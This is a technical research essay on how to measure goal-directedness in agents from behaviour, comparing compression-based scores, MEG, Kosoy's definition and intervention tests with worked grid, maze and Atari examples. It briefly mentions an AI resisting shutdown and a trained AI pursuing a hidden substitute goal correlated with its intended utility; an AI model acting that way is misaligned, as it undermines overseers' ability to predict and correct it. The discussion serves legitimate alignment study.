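Suppose a walker makes 20 random moves and the observer has 64 candidate goals. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that each goal has one best move at every step, and that the best moves for different goals are unrelated. The observer expects a goal-seeker to make the best move 70 per cent of the time and each of the other three 10 per cent of the time. Each move that matches a goal's best move then saves 1.49 bits over uniform guessing under that goal, and each move that doesn't loses 1.32 bits.

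On average, the walker matches any particular goal five times and loses 12.4 bits. It needs 11 matches to clear the 4.3-bit threshold. If the observer names the goal beforehand, that happens in 0.4 per cent of walks.

If the observer tries all 64 goals and reports the best one, 22 per cent of random walks pass a threshold set to allow at most one false alarm in 20. In 59 per cent of walks, the best goal matches at least ten moves, which is enough for a positive score.

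Subtracting the log₂ 64 = 6 bits needed to name the goal from every saving corrects for this. The walker then needs 14 matches to earn a score, and even the best of the 64 goals gets that many in only 0.2 per cent of walks. The correction works because the weights of each goal's code add up to at most 1, so the weights of a code that always uses the best goal add up to at most 64. The subtraction divides these weights by 64, which brings their total back to at most 1.

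On a real grid the search gains less than this, because neighbouring goal squares require mostly the same moves. The 6-bit penalty is therefore larger than necessary, but it's safe. An observer who thinks some goals are more likely than others can give those goals shorter names, as long as they choose the names before seeing the data.

### Fitting the model to the same data

A subtler version of the same error occurs when a measure adjusts a number instead of choosing from a list, as MEG does with the rationality parameter β. Suppose MacDermott and colleagues' mouse flips a coin in each of ten trials to decide whether to go towards the cheese. Its true MEG is zero, but ten flips usually don't split evenly. If the mouse goes towards the cheese seven times, the best-fitting β makes the model do so 70 per cent of the time, and the model then predicts the record 0.82 nats better than chance.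 Three times out of ten also gives 0.82 nats, because β can be negative. On average, the coin-flipping mouse scores 0.53 nats.

When the model includes random behaviour as an ordinary case and there is plenty of data, each fitted parameter generally adds about half a nat to the score, on average, from noise alone.

For a fixed β, averaging over a set of recorded walks gives an unbiased estimate of MEG, as MacDermott and colleagues say. If β is chosen to fit the same walks, the estimate is too high on average, but it approaches the right value as the number of walks grows. With a single walk, the extra half nat is as large as the known-utility score they report for ε = 0.4. With 50 walks, the excess is 0.01 nats per walk. Their algorithm avoids this problem by taking the policy itself as input, but a tester who has only recordings can't supply the policy.

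The false-alarm rate stays below the one-in-20 bound when the tester fits one parameter, because the bound is loose. With plenty of data, a random walker clears the 3-nat threshold 1.4 per cent of the time with one fitted parameter, 5 per cent with two, 11 per cent with three and 82 per cent with ten.

Unknown-utility MEG fits far more than ten parameters, because its neural network has 256 hidden units. How much it can fit by luck depends less on the number of parameters than on how many different utilities the network can produce. CliffWorld has 40 squares, and adding a constant to every utility doesn't change the predictions, so at most 39 numbers affect them. A random walker could still score up to about 20 nats in total by luck. Over 100 recorded walks, that is 0.2 nats per walk, about twice the published score for the nearly random policy with ε = 0.9.

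*The Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2007) makes the general point that a model with more freedom typically fits random noise better, and may beat other models for that reason alone. Extra walks average out this luck if the walker draws every move afresh. More data doesn't solve the problem for a fixed random table, because extra walks repeat the same accidents. The proof that a uniformly random policy has a MEG of zero therefore doesn't rule out a positive MEG for a random table.

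### Paying for the fit

The penalty for a fitted parameter can be calculated the same way as the penalty for a goal. The mouse's ten trials have 1,024 possible records of "towards" and "away". If each record gets the probability that its own best β assigns to it, the probabilities add up to 4.66 instead of 1. Dividing them all by 4.66 lowers every score by ln 4.66 = 1.54 nats and makes the fitted model a valid code again. The coin-flipping mouse now scores about −1 nat on average, and the 2^−k bound applies again.

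For longer records, Grünwald and Roos give a standard approximation of the penalty: half the logarithm of the number of observations for each parameter, plus a constant. The 6 bits that the eight-by-eight code used to state the number of slips were a penalty of this kind. For 39 parameters and 100 walks of 40 steps, the approximation gives about 160 nats, or 1.6 per walk, leaving out the constant. Subtracting this would barely change the score of 26.1 for the policy with ε = 0.1. The policy with ε = 0.6 scored 1.0 and would drop below zero, so 100 walks would be too few to show that it has a goal.

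Another remedy is to fit the model on some of the behaviour and score it on the rest. The model is then fixed before the scored data arrive, which is all the bound requires. A lucky fit now lowers the walker's score, because a chance pattern won't continue in the new data. If the mouse finds the cheese ten times out of ten in the fitting data, however, the best β is infinite, and a single miss in the new data makes the score minus infinity. Grünwald and Roos recommend slightly smoothed estimates for this reason. They also describe a version that uses all the data, in which the model predicts each observation after fitting only the earlier ones.

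To test a goal fitted to a random table of moves, the tester has to hold back squares rather than walks. A second walk over the same squares repeats the same moves, so an overfitted goal still gets a full score. Each entry in the table was drawn separately, so a goal fitted to one half of the board gives no information about the moves in the other half.

### Scoring many random policies

Charges and held-out data both require the tester to understand the estimator. When it is a large network with an unreliable fitting procedure, it may be simpler to run the whole procedure on many random policies and see what they get. If M random policies go through the same fitting, on the same grid and with walks of the same length, and r of them score at least as high as the agent, then

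p = (r + 1) / (M + 1)

is a valid significance level. It stays valid even if the score isn't a code length at all. The drawback is the number of runs. Reaching the 5 per cent level takes at least 19 controls, the 1 per cent level takes 99, and one in a million takes 999,999, whereas a valid code only has to save 20 bits. A tester would also want two sets of controls, one that draws every move afresh and one with fixed tables, because an estimator that overfits will give the tables much higher scores.

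None of the published tests appears to set its threshold this way. Orseau et al. and Langosco et al. each reported one randomly moving path, and a test with a single control cannot give a p-value below one half.

### Is goal-directedness rare among random policies?

The 2^−k bound covers codes that someone has written down. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, has asked a similar question about an idealised measure that allows every computable goal. Kosoy's "goal-directed intelligence" is, roughly, the complexity of the simplest policy that does equally well, minus the complexity of the goal and beliefs that explain the behaviour.

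Kosoy conjectures that if a random process draws policies, their average score is at most a constant multiple of the complexity of that process. A simple process would then produce policies with low scores on average. By Markov's inequality, high scores would also be rare, but the bound on their probability is much weaker than the one for codes. It halves only when the score doubles, whereas the bound for codes halves with every additional bit.

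Kosoy also believes a looser statement can be proved, that for any computable random process and any small probability, there is some score the process reaches with less than that probability. Kosoy proves neither claim. Even if both are true, neither would supply a threshold for an experiment, because the conjecture's constant is unspecified and the looser statement gives no value for the score.

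## Are constant and reflexive policies credited with goals?

A walker that always goes right passes every check for whether its pattern is due to chance. The pattern is real and continues on squares the observer held back. Few patterns have a shorter description, which is a problem for any measure that treats a short description as a sign of a goal.

Michele Campolo, an AI alignment researcher, proposed such a sign. A lookup table made without a goal lists an action for every observation, so its description grows with the environment. A policy for leaving a maze can come from a short reward rule and an algorithm that finds the best moves. The rule gives the exit a reward of 1 and every other square the same small penalty. Neither the rule nor the algorithm gets longer when the maze gets bigger. Campolo took this kind of brevity to indicate a goal.

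Rohin Shah, who summarised the proposal for an alignment research newsletter, thought it reasonable as one aspect of goal-directedness but not sufficient. Shah would not call the policy "always choose action A" goal-directed, yet its description is even shorter and doesn't get longer in a bigger maze.

Campolo agreed about the example, mainly because this agent does nothing to make sure it can still perform A if something goes wrong. Another suggestion from the same discussion, which Campolo found useful, was that the policy's goal is only about its own output, whereas people usually think of goals as being about the world.

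The first reply works only where something can go wrong. On a grid, nothing stops the walker from choosing "right", even against a wall, so it never fails at the goal "choose right". The second reply makes a large difference to the score. If rewards may depend on moves, a goal-based code for the eight-by-eight grid can specify "go right" in 2 bits and record that the walker never slips in another 6. That saves 118 of the 126 bits that uniform guessing takes, nearly twice as much as a flawless planner saves. If rewards may depend only on squares, the saving falls to 25 bits, which is still too high for a walker without a goal.

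Neither reply addresses the comparison. A short description of the behaviour that includes a goal is not evidence of that goal if an equally short description omits it. The score should measure how many bits the goal removes relative to the shortest goal-free description. For this walker, that description only names a move, which takes 2 bits, so a goal can remove at most 2 bits.

### Kosoy's definition

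Kosoy's measure of goal-directed intelligence makes this comparison. In full, the definition is

g = C(simplest policy that does at least as well) − C(goal) − C(beliefs)

C is complexity, the goal is a utility function, and the beliefs are a probability distribution over environments. Kosoy measures the complexity of the beliefs by how far they diverge from a default distribution that favours simple environments. An observer may choose the goal and beliefs that maximise g.

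Every policy does at least as well as itself, so neither the first term nor the score can exceed the policy's own complexity. "Always choose A" therefore scores a few bits at most. A fixed random table that soon just moves back and forth between two squares can get close to the maximum under MEG, but it also scores very little on this measure, because a few fixed moves followed by "up, down, up, down" would do equally well.

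An older measure, by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, scores a policy by its expected utility over all computable environments, giving more weight to simple ones. Which environments count as simple depends on the programming language. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), Kosoy's overview of this research, criticizes the measure because no useful theorem limits how much the choice of language matters. In Kosoy's example, the language makes a constant policy count as the most intelligent possible, because the top-scoring agent expects any action other than the one it keeps repeating to lead to an inescapable "hell". Kosoy's own measure changes by at most a constant between languages, as description lengths do.

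The thermostat is a harder case because researchers have long disagreed about whether such simple feedback systems are agents. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) recount this disagreement in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* and recommend asking in what sense a thermostat behaves as if it were an agent, whatever else a "true" agent may need. Kosoy's definition gives the thermostat a score of about zero, because its rule is about as short as its goal, and explaining it by its goal also requires specifying the belief that the heater warms the room. A controller that planned a day ahead around the weather and the price of electricity might score higher, because its goal would still be short, but any rule that performed as well would probably be much longer.

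A chess program's goal is checkmate and its beliefs are mostly the rules, so both fit on a page. Its neural network may have millions of weights, but the policy can be described much more briefly, by a program that trains the network and then runs it. An even shorter program could search every line of play to the end. If computing time doesn't count, that program needs only the rules, the goal and a few lines of search code. Even perfect play would then score no more than the length of those few lines, provided the beliefs take as much space to describe as the rules.

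Kosoy's first remedy was to include computation in the measure of complexity. Complexity becomes a weighted sum of program length, running time, memory, and the time and memory used in advance, for example in training. The sum uses the logarithms of the times, so trying all strings of n bits adds about as much complexity as writing down n bits.

The score depends heavily on how much each resource is penalized. Claude Shannon estimated that there are about 10^120, or 2^400, possible chess games. If only running time is penalized, at one bit per doubling, searching all of them adds 400 bits, the length of about fifty characters of text. A chess program could then score a few hundred bits at most, however large its network. A larger penalty would allow a higher score, and Kosoy doesn't specify the penalties.

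Kosoy later noticed that the definition isn't empty even when computation is unlimited. The default beliefs mix all computable environments, and no program can compute the best policy for that mixture. Ideal agents therefore get high scores, but this doesn't help with chess, where a short program can still run an exhaustive search.

Nobody appears to have computed g for an actual agent, and Kosoy lists the difficulty of computing it as an open problem. Showing that an agent's score is high is difficult because it requires proving that no simple policy does as well as the agent. Showing that the score is low is much easier, because it takes only one simple policy that does as well.

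### Holding down one button

Atari games provide many such policies. In *The Arcade Learning Environment*, Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues (2012) tested learning agents on 55 games for the Atari 2600, a home console whose joystick and button allow 18 actions. As a baseline, they repeated a single action throughout the game and reported the score of the best of the 18.

They compared it with five versions of a learning agent, which differed in how they encoded the screen or the console's memory. Each agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 more without learning. The results are averages over 30 such trials. They also tested UCT, a form of Monte Carlo tree search that used the game software to look ahead.

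| Game | Random actions | Best single action | Best learning agent | UCT planner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.0 | 21.0 | 19.1 | 0.4 |
| Centipede | 2,805 | 16,527 | 8,804 | 110,422 |
| Road Runner | 36 | 900 | 68 | 38,725 |
| Tennis | −24.0 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 2.8 |
| Asterix | 288 | 650 | 987 | 290,700 |
| H.E.R.O. | 712 | 0 | 6,459 | 12,860 |

Repeating the best single action beat all five learning agents in ten of the 55 games. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, it won by not playing, which avoids losing points. Bellemare and colleagues had to limit the length of episodes partly because an agent can make Tennis last forever by refusing to serve. In other games the constant policy earned points. In Asterix it scored 650, while a person who had never played Atari games averaged 620.

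These learning agents used simple linear formulas, and later systems play most of the games far better. But the constant policies still earn the same points, which matters for any measure that depends on points. Among policies that beat chance, known-utility MEG ranks those with higher average reward as more goal-directed. In all ten games, the constant policy beat both random play and the learning agents, so known-utility MEG would rank it as more goal-directed than agents trained on the game's own reward.

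Kosoy's definition avoids this ranking. With the game's points as the goal, no learning agent in those ten games can score more than the 4.2 bits needed to name one of 18 actions, plus the small fixed length of a program that repeats an action. This is fair, since the points give no evidence that the agents did anything that repeating one action couldn't do.

Freeway shows that points can also mislead in the other direction, by making a real planner look almost aimless. The player guides a chicken across a road full of cars. UCT searches for points, so its objective is known exactly, but it earned 0.4 while the best single action earned 21. Random play earned nothing, so the planner's trial sequences, which covered at most five seconds, probably almost never got the chicken across.

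A tester can find such games with little compute by running every constant action first. If one of them does well, a high score in that game doesn't distinguish a goal from a reflex, and the tester should choose another game or measure agents against the best constant action instead of random play. H.E.R.O. is a much better test than Freeway because no constant action scores any points in it.

### A goal-free language that contains a planner

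The goal-free side of the comparison can also be too powerful. As Orseau and colleagues noted, if it allows any computer program, it includes a planner. When that planner is c bits long,

L(goal-free) ≤ L(goal-based) + c

No goal can then save more than c bits, however much behaviour the observer records.

Suppose a compact route planner takes 1,000 bits to write down. The goal can then save at most 1,000 bits compared with a goal-free language that includes the planner. On the eight-by-eight grid, this limit has no effect, because the goal saves only 65 bits compared with uniform guessing. The goal saves about 1,660 bits on a 40-by-40 grid and about 10,170 on a 100-by-100 grid, so the limit reduces both savings to 1,000.

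A lead of 1,000 bits would still be strong evidence that the walker is a planner. But the score doesn't measure how goal-directed the walker is, because it is the same for both grids. The score also depends on the language. A language with a built-in planning command would reduce c, and therefore the whole score, to a few bits.

Orseau and colleagues consider using a "speed prior", which gives less weight to programs that take longer to produce the behaviour. A goal-free program with a planner hidden inside it would then be penalised for the time it spends planning, so the limit on how much a goal-based description can save becomes much looser.

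This creates a new problem, because the time penalty doesn't apply to the planning in the goal-based description. A simple version of the penalty adds one bit for every doubling of running time. For example, a random table for the eight-by-eight grid takes 126 bits as a goal-free program, plus about 10 for time if the walk takes 1,000 computing steps to reproduce. A reward that copies the table also takes about 126 bits, but turning it back into moves adds none. The goal-based total is therefore about 10 bits lower, and the same method works for any policy, so every policy looks goal-directed.

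To compensate, Orseau and colleagues suggest penalizing goals more heavily, for example by counting their length twice. The copied table then counts as 252 bits when treated as a goal, and the goal-free program scores much better. For a planner heading for a particular square, the goal counts as 12 bits instead of 6, which makes little difference.

Doubling doesn't help with Shah's example. "Always go right" takes 2 bits to name, which comes to 12 bits as a goal-free program once the time penalty is added. The goal "choose right" takes only 4 bits even after doubling. The constant policy therefore still looks like an agent, by a margin that grows with the length of the walk. Doubling penalizes long, contrived goals, so a tester would need another rule for short ones, such as a ban on rewards for moves. Orseau and colleagues offered the factor of two only as an example and didn't test it.

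The small reactive tables in their experiments were a simpler remedy, but a reflex can depend on something the tables leave out, such as the number of steps since the last turn. The reflex then looks less regular than it is, and a goal may fit it better than any rule the tables allow.

### Goals that fit everything

A policy can be optimal for a goal that does not explain it. The simplest such goal is a constant reward, for which all policies are optimal. McGregor and colleagues prove that every system, even one that acts at random, has at least a trivial interpretation in terms of a goal and beliefs. In their framework, the observer imagines an environment the system "believes" it is in and an event that counts as success, then asks whether the system makes success as likely as possible. Every system meets this test if success is certain whatever it does.

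A compression-based score gives no credit for such a goal, because the goal doesn't help predict the next move. It would count only under a test of whether behaviour is optimal for some goal.

A reward that copies the policy is harder to dismiss because it predicts every move. Armstrong and Mindermann study such goals by splitting a policy into a reward and a planner, where a planner is any rule that turns rewards into policies. Three degenerate splits are always possible:

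- a reward of zero everywhere, with a planner that ignores the reward and follows the policy anyway
- the copying reward, with a greedy planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward
- the negative of the copying reward, with a planner that takes the action with the lowest

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that all three degenerate splits are about as short as any split can be. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so no split can be much shorter than the policy. The degenerate splits aren't much longer than the policy, because a few short operations, such as finding a maximum, turn the policy into any of them. The proof assumes only a language that can express these operations briefly. A preference for simplicity therefore can't exclude the degenerate splits.

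Penalizing computing time doesn't exclude the degenerate splits either. A planner that ignores its reward runs as fast as the policy. The greedy planner has to run the policy once for each possible action, unless it can read the reward's source code, in which case it can find the policy there and run it only once. Some people have suggested requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would still allow one degenerate split in some states and another in the rest.

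Daniel Kokotajlo, another alignment researcher, pointed out a gap in the argument. The degenerate splits all contain the policy, so if the shortest way to produce the policy is through the agent's real planner and goal, they have to contain those too, and the real split is slightly shorter. Armstrong and Mindermann doubt this holds for humans, because a sensible account of a person has to include a lot of information about biases. For example, an irrelevant number can change what people will pay for something, and the account would have to specify why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

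A hand-coded planner has no such biases. On a large grid, the shortest program for its table is probably the planner and the goal, so Kokotajlo's condition holds and the correct split is the simplest. But it is simpler only by the few bits needed to turn a policy into a degenerate split, and more observation doesn't increase that margin, because all the splits predict the same moves. For the walker that always goes right, the shortest description is just the move, and any split into planner and reward makes it longer.

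Kosoy disagrees with Armstrong and Mindermann more fundamentally. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy accepts that every policy has a copying reward but maintains that an observer can still work out an agent's utility function from behaviour alone.

Much of the disagreement comes from applying simplicity to different things. Armstrong and Mindermann look for the shortest combination of planner and reward, and the copying reward is among the best by that standard. Kosoy looks for a goal much simpler than any policy that serves it equally well. The copying reward is as complex as the policy, so it scores about zero. A reversed goal, such as "stay away from the exit" for a walker that heads for the exit, can't score highly either, because many very simple policies serve that goal better than the walker's does.

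Like other compression-based scores, Kosoy's relies on the assumption that agents perform well as measured by their own goals. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind "normative" and argue that any solution needs some, because they can't be derived from observation. Their theorem is therefore compatible with Kosoy's definition, but whether this one assumption is enough remains open.

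Kosoy conjectured that, at least for very intelligent agents, if two goals both give a policy a high enough score, the best policy for one is nearly the best for the other. An observer who chose the wrong goal would then lose little by acting on it. Kosoy later concluded that the formal version of this conjecture was probably false, though a different version might still hold.

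## Can a score tell a planner from a lookup table that acts the same way?

Kosoy's measure, like MEG and the agent-versus-device probability, depends only on what a policy does. It therefore gives a planner and a lookup table the same score if they make the same moves.

In *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, Rohin Shah describes two systems that play tic-tac-toe perfectly. One is a program that reads the rules and the position and finds the best move by minimax, a search that assumes both sides will play as well as they can. The other is a table that lists the program's move for each of the 4,520 positions in which a player still has to move. Intuitively, the program is trying to win and the table isn't, but no opponent could tell them apart by their moves.

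Refining the codes can't help, and neither can the classifier, which received the tree-search planners in Taxi as plain tables of moves.

Shah separates the minimax program from the lookup table by reversing the rules of tic-tac-toe, so that getting three in a row loses. The program still plays perfectly, but the table keeps making rows of three and loses to any sensible opponent. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the program takes the rules as an input and the table takes only the position. Without the new rules, the program would also make rows of three.

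### Does the table have a goal?

One answer is that the planner and the lookup table should get the same score. *three levels of motivation* discusses Tiffany, a tic-tac-toe program whose maker played through every game and hard-coded the responses, and argues that if Tiffany plays well enough, it is "still best described as optimising for tic tac toe performance". Dennett's intentional stance leads to the same answer. Orseau and colleagues similarly remark that AlphaGo's policy network is easiest to describe by its goal, although it only reacts. A short description of the goal predicts thousands of entries, however the system produces them.

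Shah answers that people attribute goals to predict what a system will do in new circumstances. Someone who worries that an AI system will resist being switched off is making such a prediction. Saying that the table wants to win correctly predicts its moves under the old rules but not under the new ones. An observer could correct the prediction by saying that the table's goal is to make the moves it lists, but a description of that goal would be as long as the table.

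A commenter on Shah's post points out that a goal went into making the table, since somebody had to work out the moves. Shah agrees, but adds that the goal need not be inside the system. This seems right, and the goal's role in choosing the moves explains why the table compresses so well. The short description is good evidence that something once pursued the goal, but it doesn't show that anything is still pursuing it.

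Both sides judge a goal by how well it predicts the agent's behavior, and they disagree only about which situations the predictions must cover. An experimenter can settle this by specifying those situations in advance.

### A copied table in ten mazes

No one appears to have published compression-based scores for a planner and a lookup table of its moves across several environments, but a small case is easy to work out. Suppose an eight-by-eight maze has its exit near the centre and exactly one route between any two squares. Each of the 63 squares other than the exit then has one best move, so there are no ties to encode. The planner computes its moves from the walls, and the table stores the 63 moves it computed for this maze.

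Suppose we draw nine more mazes of the same kind at random, keeping the exit where it is. The planner computes new moves for each maze, while the table keeps its old ones. In a new maze, the table's move is the best one on about 20 of the 63 squares. That is more than a quarter of them, mainly because squares along the edge have fewer ways out.

The goal-based code is the one from the open grid, and it names the goal once for all the mazes.

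| Mazes scored | Uniform guessing | Saved for the planner | Saved for the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original maze only | 126 bits | 114 bits | 114 bits |
| All ten | 1,260 bits | 1,245 bits | 30 bits |
| Nine new mazes only | 1,134 bits | 1,119 bits | −1 bit |

The planner and the lookup table score the same on the original maze, but on the new ones the lookup table does no better than guessing. The middle row needs careful reading because its thirty bits, though far more than a random walker would save by luck, all come from the maze the experimenter copied. A tester who knows which maze that was should leave it out. Otherwise, the tester can check the savings on each maze separately, where a single success among ten would stand out.

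The lookup table is even easier to identify with the baseline for fixed tables, which uses bits only for the first move from each square. This baseline encodes all 630 of the table's moves in 126 bits, about 1,100 fewer than the goal-based code uses. It can't encode the planner's moves at all, because the planner makes different moves from the same square in different mazes.

Moving the exit but not the walls would be a much weaker test. If the new exit is 20 steps from the old one, only the 19 squares between them get a new best move, so the table still looks competent over most of the board. An observer who may choose any square as the goal will also find that "reach the old exit" fits the table perfectly. This is why Langosco and colleagues' scripted path to the goal's former location looked like an agent's. Moving the exit helps show which goal fits, but the tester has to move walls to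 find out whether the moves depend on the maze.

A larger table could pass the ten-maze test by listing moves for all ten mazes, and a large enough table could in principle pass any fixed set of tests the same way. But there are about 10^26 mazes of this kind on an eight-by-eight board, so a table that covered a billion of them would almost certainly not cover one drawn at random. The tester should therefore draw the mazes after the system is finished, from a collection too large to store.

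Even then, something much simpler than a planner can score quite well. A walker that keeps its right hand on the wall reaches the exit of every such maze. Suppose it takes 62 moves, of which 23 lead into dead ends, 23 lead back out and 16 make up the direct route. Only the 23 moves into dead ends count as slips, and the goal-based code saves about 20 bits over uniform guessing. The wall-follower therefore scores across mazes as if it had a goal, which it doesn't. A reactive code that uses the nearby walls and the last move would predict its moves almost completely, so testing in new mazes still requires a good goal-free baseline.

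### Changing what the actions do

A different change does distinguish the wall-follower from the planner. Suppose the experimenter swaps the walker's left and right controls and tells the planner about the swap. The planner computes new moves, while the wall-follower keeps applying its old rule.

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it intended with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, so the best choice is to go right.

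If the experimenter puts the cheese mostly on the left, a mouse that has learned of the change goes left. If the cheese stays mostly on the right but the ice usually makes the mouse slip the wrong way, it also does best by choosing left. A mouse that responds to both changes is an agent by this definition, while one that always chooses right isn't.

To find out what the mouse values, the experimenter next makes the cheese independent of where the mouse ends up and changes the ice again. A mouse that only wants cheese no longer has a reason to respond, because its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn these tests into an algorithm that varies one feature of the world at a time, and prove that it identifies decisions and goals correctly under certain assumptions. One assumption is that an agent never switches between equally good policies without a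 reason. A planner that broke ties differently after an irrelevant change would violate this assumption, and could seem to care about something it ignores.

By this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent, because it would behave the same way if it were connected to a cooler instead of a heater. Kenton and colleagues do count the thermostat together with its designers as an agent, because the designers would have built it differently for a cooler. Similarly, they count the training process of most reinforcement-learning systems as an agent, but not the finished policy, which no longer changes. A trained Taxi driver is a table of 500 moves, so by this standard it belongs with the copied maze table, although most testers would want it to pass. The tester has to decide beforehand whether "the system" includes whatever produced the policy.

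MacDermott and colleagues, who took their inspiration from this work, have several objections to it:

- The algorithm needs someone to label some variables as "mechanisms", such as the rule that decides where the cheese goes, but nothing in the definition says what makes a variable a mechanism. The algorithm finds an agent in the mouse example when the cheese's location carries that label, and no agent when the location is an ordinary variable.
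- It assumes that some of the variables in the model already represent the agent's utility.
- Its answer is yes or no, with no degrees in between.
- It is a theoretical procedure, and nobody can readily apply it in practice.

The labelling problem is the most serious of these. The choice to call the maze an input to the walker or a fact about its world is often arbitrary, and the verdict shouldn't depend on it. The practical objection matters less for a known agent in a small simulation, where changing the world takes almost no effort.

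MacDermott and colleagues say MEG's main drawback is that it fails to generalise beyond the situations it covers. They suggest that running MEG on the results of interventions may fix this, and that after an intervention a "true" goal might still predict behaviour well while a spurious one would not. They leave both ideas for future work.

Their mouse example shows how much the set of situations could affect the score. A mouse that always goes the same way scored zero because the cheese could be on either side. If the cheese were always on the side the mouse chooses, the same mouse would get the maximum score. The tester would only need to change the set of situations used for the average, not the formula. The ten-maze test also changes this set. It is a compromise between the two approaches because it borrows the changed environments from Kenton and colleagues but keeps a score in bits.

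### The sceptics

Three papers from 2025 raise doubts that changing the environment may not remove. In *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, McGregor and colleagues question whether agents can be distinguished from non-agents, even in principle, by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some task. They prove that every deterministic policy is the only optimal policy for some task. This result also covers the ten mazes, because they define a system's behaviour as its response to every possible sequence of inputs, including inputs nobody has tried. Under that definition the copied table is still a deterministic policy, and it is the only optimal one for the task of making exactly its own moves. Adding mazes gives the observer more behaviour to explain, but there will always be some task that explains it.

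The argument defeats any test that only checks whether a suitable task exists, but it is much weaker against a score that counts the length of the goal. Their other objection, that Orseau and colleagues take the classes of agents and non-agents for granted, also matters less here, because the experimenter supplies the classes when the agents are known. A test can then check whether the score recovers those labels, though it can't establish that they are the right ones for anything else.

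McGregor and colleagues also show that random behaviour can be uniquely optimal for a system with limited memory, which complicates using a random walker as a negative control. In the type of problem they use, a driver has to take the second of two identical exits but can't remember whether the first has gone by. The best policy without memory is to toss a coin at each exit. A random walker is therefore a safe control only if it can tell the squares apart, as it can on the boards here.

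*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* challenges the choice of goal. When a mouse runs to the cheese, its goal might be this piece of cheese, any cheese, anything yellow or an end to hunger, and each goal predicts different behavior if the experimenter changes the food. By the same objection, the copied table in the maze example perfectly pursues the goal "solve the first maze". It fails only because the tester decided that the goal was to solve mazes in general. Whoever picks the new environments has in effect picked the goal, so the score can't be an objective property of the system.

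That conclusion is hard to avoid for an animal or a large neural network. It matters less for the planner, because its code takes any maze as input and the tester can read the range of mazes from the program. Such measures may still have practical value, according to the paper, if their users state the assumptions and keep to suitable settings. A score meets that condition when it is reported "over random mazes of this kind, for goals of this kind", rather than as a bare claim that a system is 80 per cent goal-directed.

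Some of the paper's other examples are less damaging. In one, there is no cheese, so no strategy does better than wandering at random. MEG then gives every policy zero, which the paper treats as a problem because zero is also the highest score available. But MEG is right to find zero evidence when nothing the mouse does makes a difference.

Inspecting a system's code can distinguish a lookup table from a search program, but neural networks are harder to read. The paper reports an experiment with up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks, in which a second classifier was used to predict from the weights which task a network had learned. It did no better than chance. The experiment tested only one crude way of reading weights, and the paper notes that the type of classifier may explain the failure, but the result shows that access to the internals doesn't settle the question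 by itself.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that an AI system maximises a utility the observer can see and has accurate beliefs about the effects of its actions in the familiar environment. Even under these strong assumptions, the system's behaviour there may not be enough for the observer to predict what it will do elsewhere, because the observer doesn't know its model of the world.

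Bellot and colleagues give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments for patients whose blood pressure also affects recovery. They construct two models of the disease that agree on everything anyone could observe in the original patients, but differ once a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure at one level. In the first model, treatment A then works for 80 per cent of patients and treatment B for 20 per cent. In the second, A works for 40 per cent and B for 80. The AI will choose A if it has learned the first model and B if it has learned the second.

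From the original data, the observer can infer that A's advantage over B in the AI's estimate lies between −0.4 and +0.8, out of a possible range of −1 to +1. This doesn't rule out either treatment, though data from further environments can narrow the range. But if the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will change, and not how, they can't rule out anything from the original behaviour.

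A high score in one maze, or in ten, doesn't justify predictions about how a system will act in an arbitrary new environment, even if the system does pursue a goal. Testing on known agents avoids most of this difficulty. The experimenter can run the planner in the new maze instead of predicting its moves, and can check the planner's model of the world, having written it. The bounds also don't help anyone recognise a copied table, because they rest on the assumption that the system chooses its actions using a model of the world.

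Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that has learned to pursue something only correlated with the utility the observer sees. If nobody knows how close the correlation is, the familiar behaviour again rules out nothing. If the AI's own measure records recovered patients as recovered at least 90 per cent of the time, A's advantage must lie between −0.64 and +0.82. A trained agent can have a hidden substitute goal of this kind, but a hand-written planner can't, because its goal is in its code.

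## Is the objective really known for agents trained in procedurally generated games?

The experimenter knows for certain only the reward used to train an agent. In games that generate a new level for every attempt, the experimenter can test how well that reward describes the agent's objective by changing the levels after training and watching where the agent goes.

Much of this research uses Procgen, a set of arcade-style games from OpenAI. As *Context Value Informed In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes it, the agent sees a 64 by 64 pixel image, chooses from 15 actions, and plays levels that vary in layout, dynamics and appearance. In CoinRun, the agent runs and jumps past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. In Maze, it is a mouse looking for cheese. *A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) follows a common protocol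 of training on 500 levels of a game and then measuring performance on the full range of levels.

### Many levels, one goal

A description of the agent has to specify "reach the coin" only once, however many levels the agent plays, while the savings add up. Suppose a simplified CoinRun has four distinct moves and a level takes 40 steps. The agent makes the best move for its goal on 90 per cent of steps and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. Knowing the goal and the slip rate then saves 1.37 bits a step over uniform guessing, or 55 bits a level. Over N levels,

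net saving = 55 × N − L(goal)

The table compares this with descriptions that need new information for every level.

| Description | What it costs | Net saving, 1 level | 100 levels | 10,000 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Coin", from a list of 1,000 candidates | 10 bits once | 45 | 5,480 | 548,990 |
| "Coin", with a program that finds it in the image | 10,000 bits once | −9,945 | −4,510 | 539,000 |
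| A separate target for each level | 10 bits a level | 45 | 4,490 | 449,000 |
| A list of the agent's moves | 80 bits a level | 0 | 0 | 0 |

After 183 levels, even the 10,000-bit program has saved enough bits to offset its own length. A list of moves never does, and targets made up separately for each level fall further behind with every level. The length of the goal's description could decide the result on a single small board, but it hardly matters over thousands of levels, provided the same goal works in all of them.

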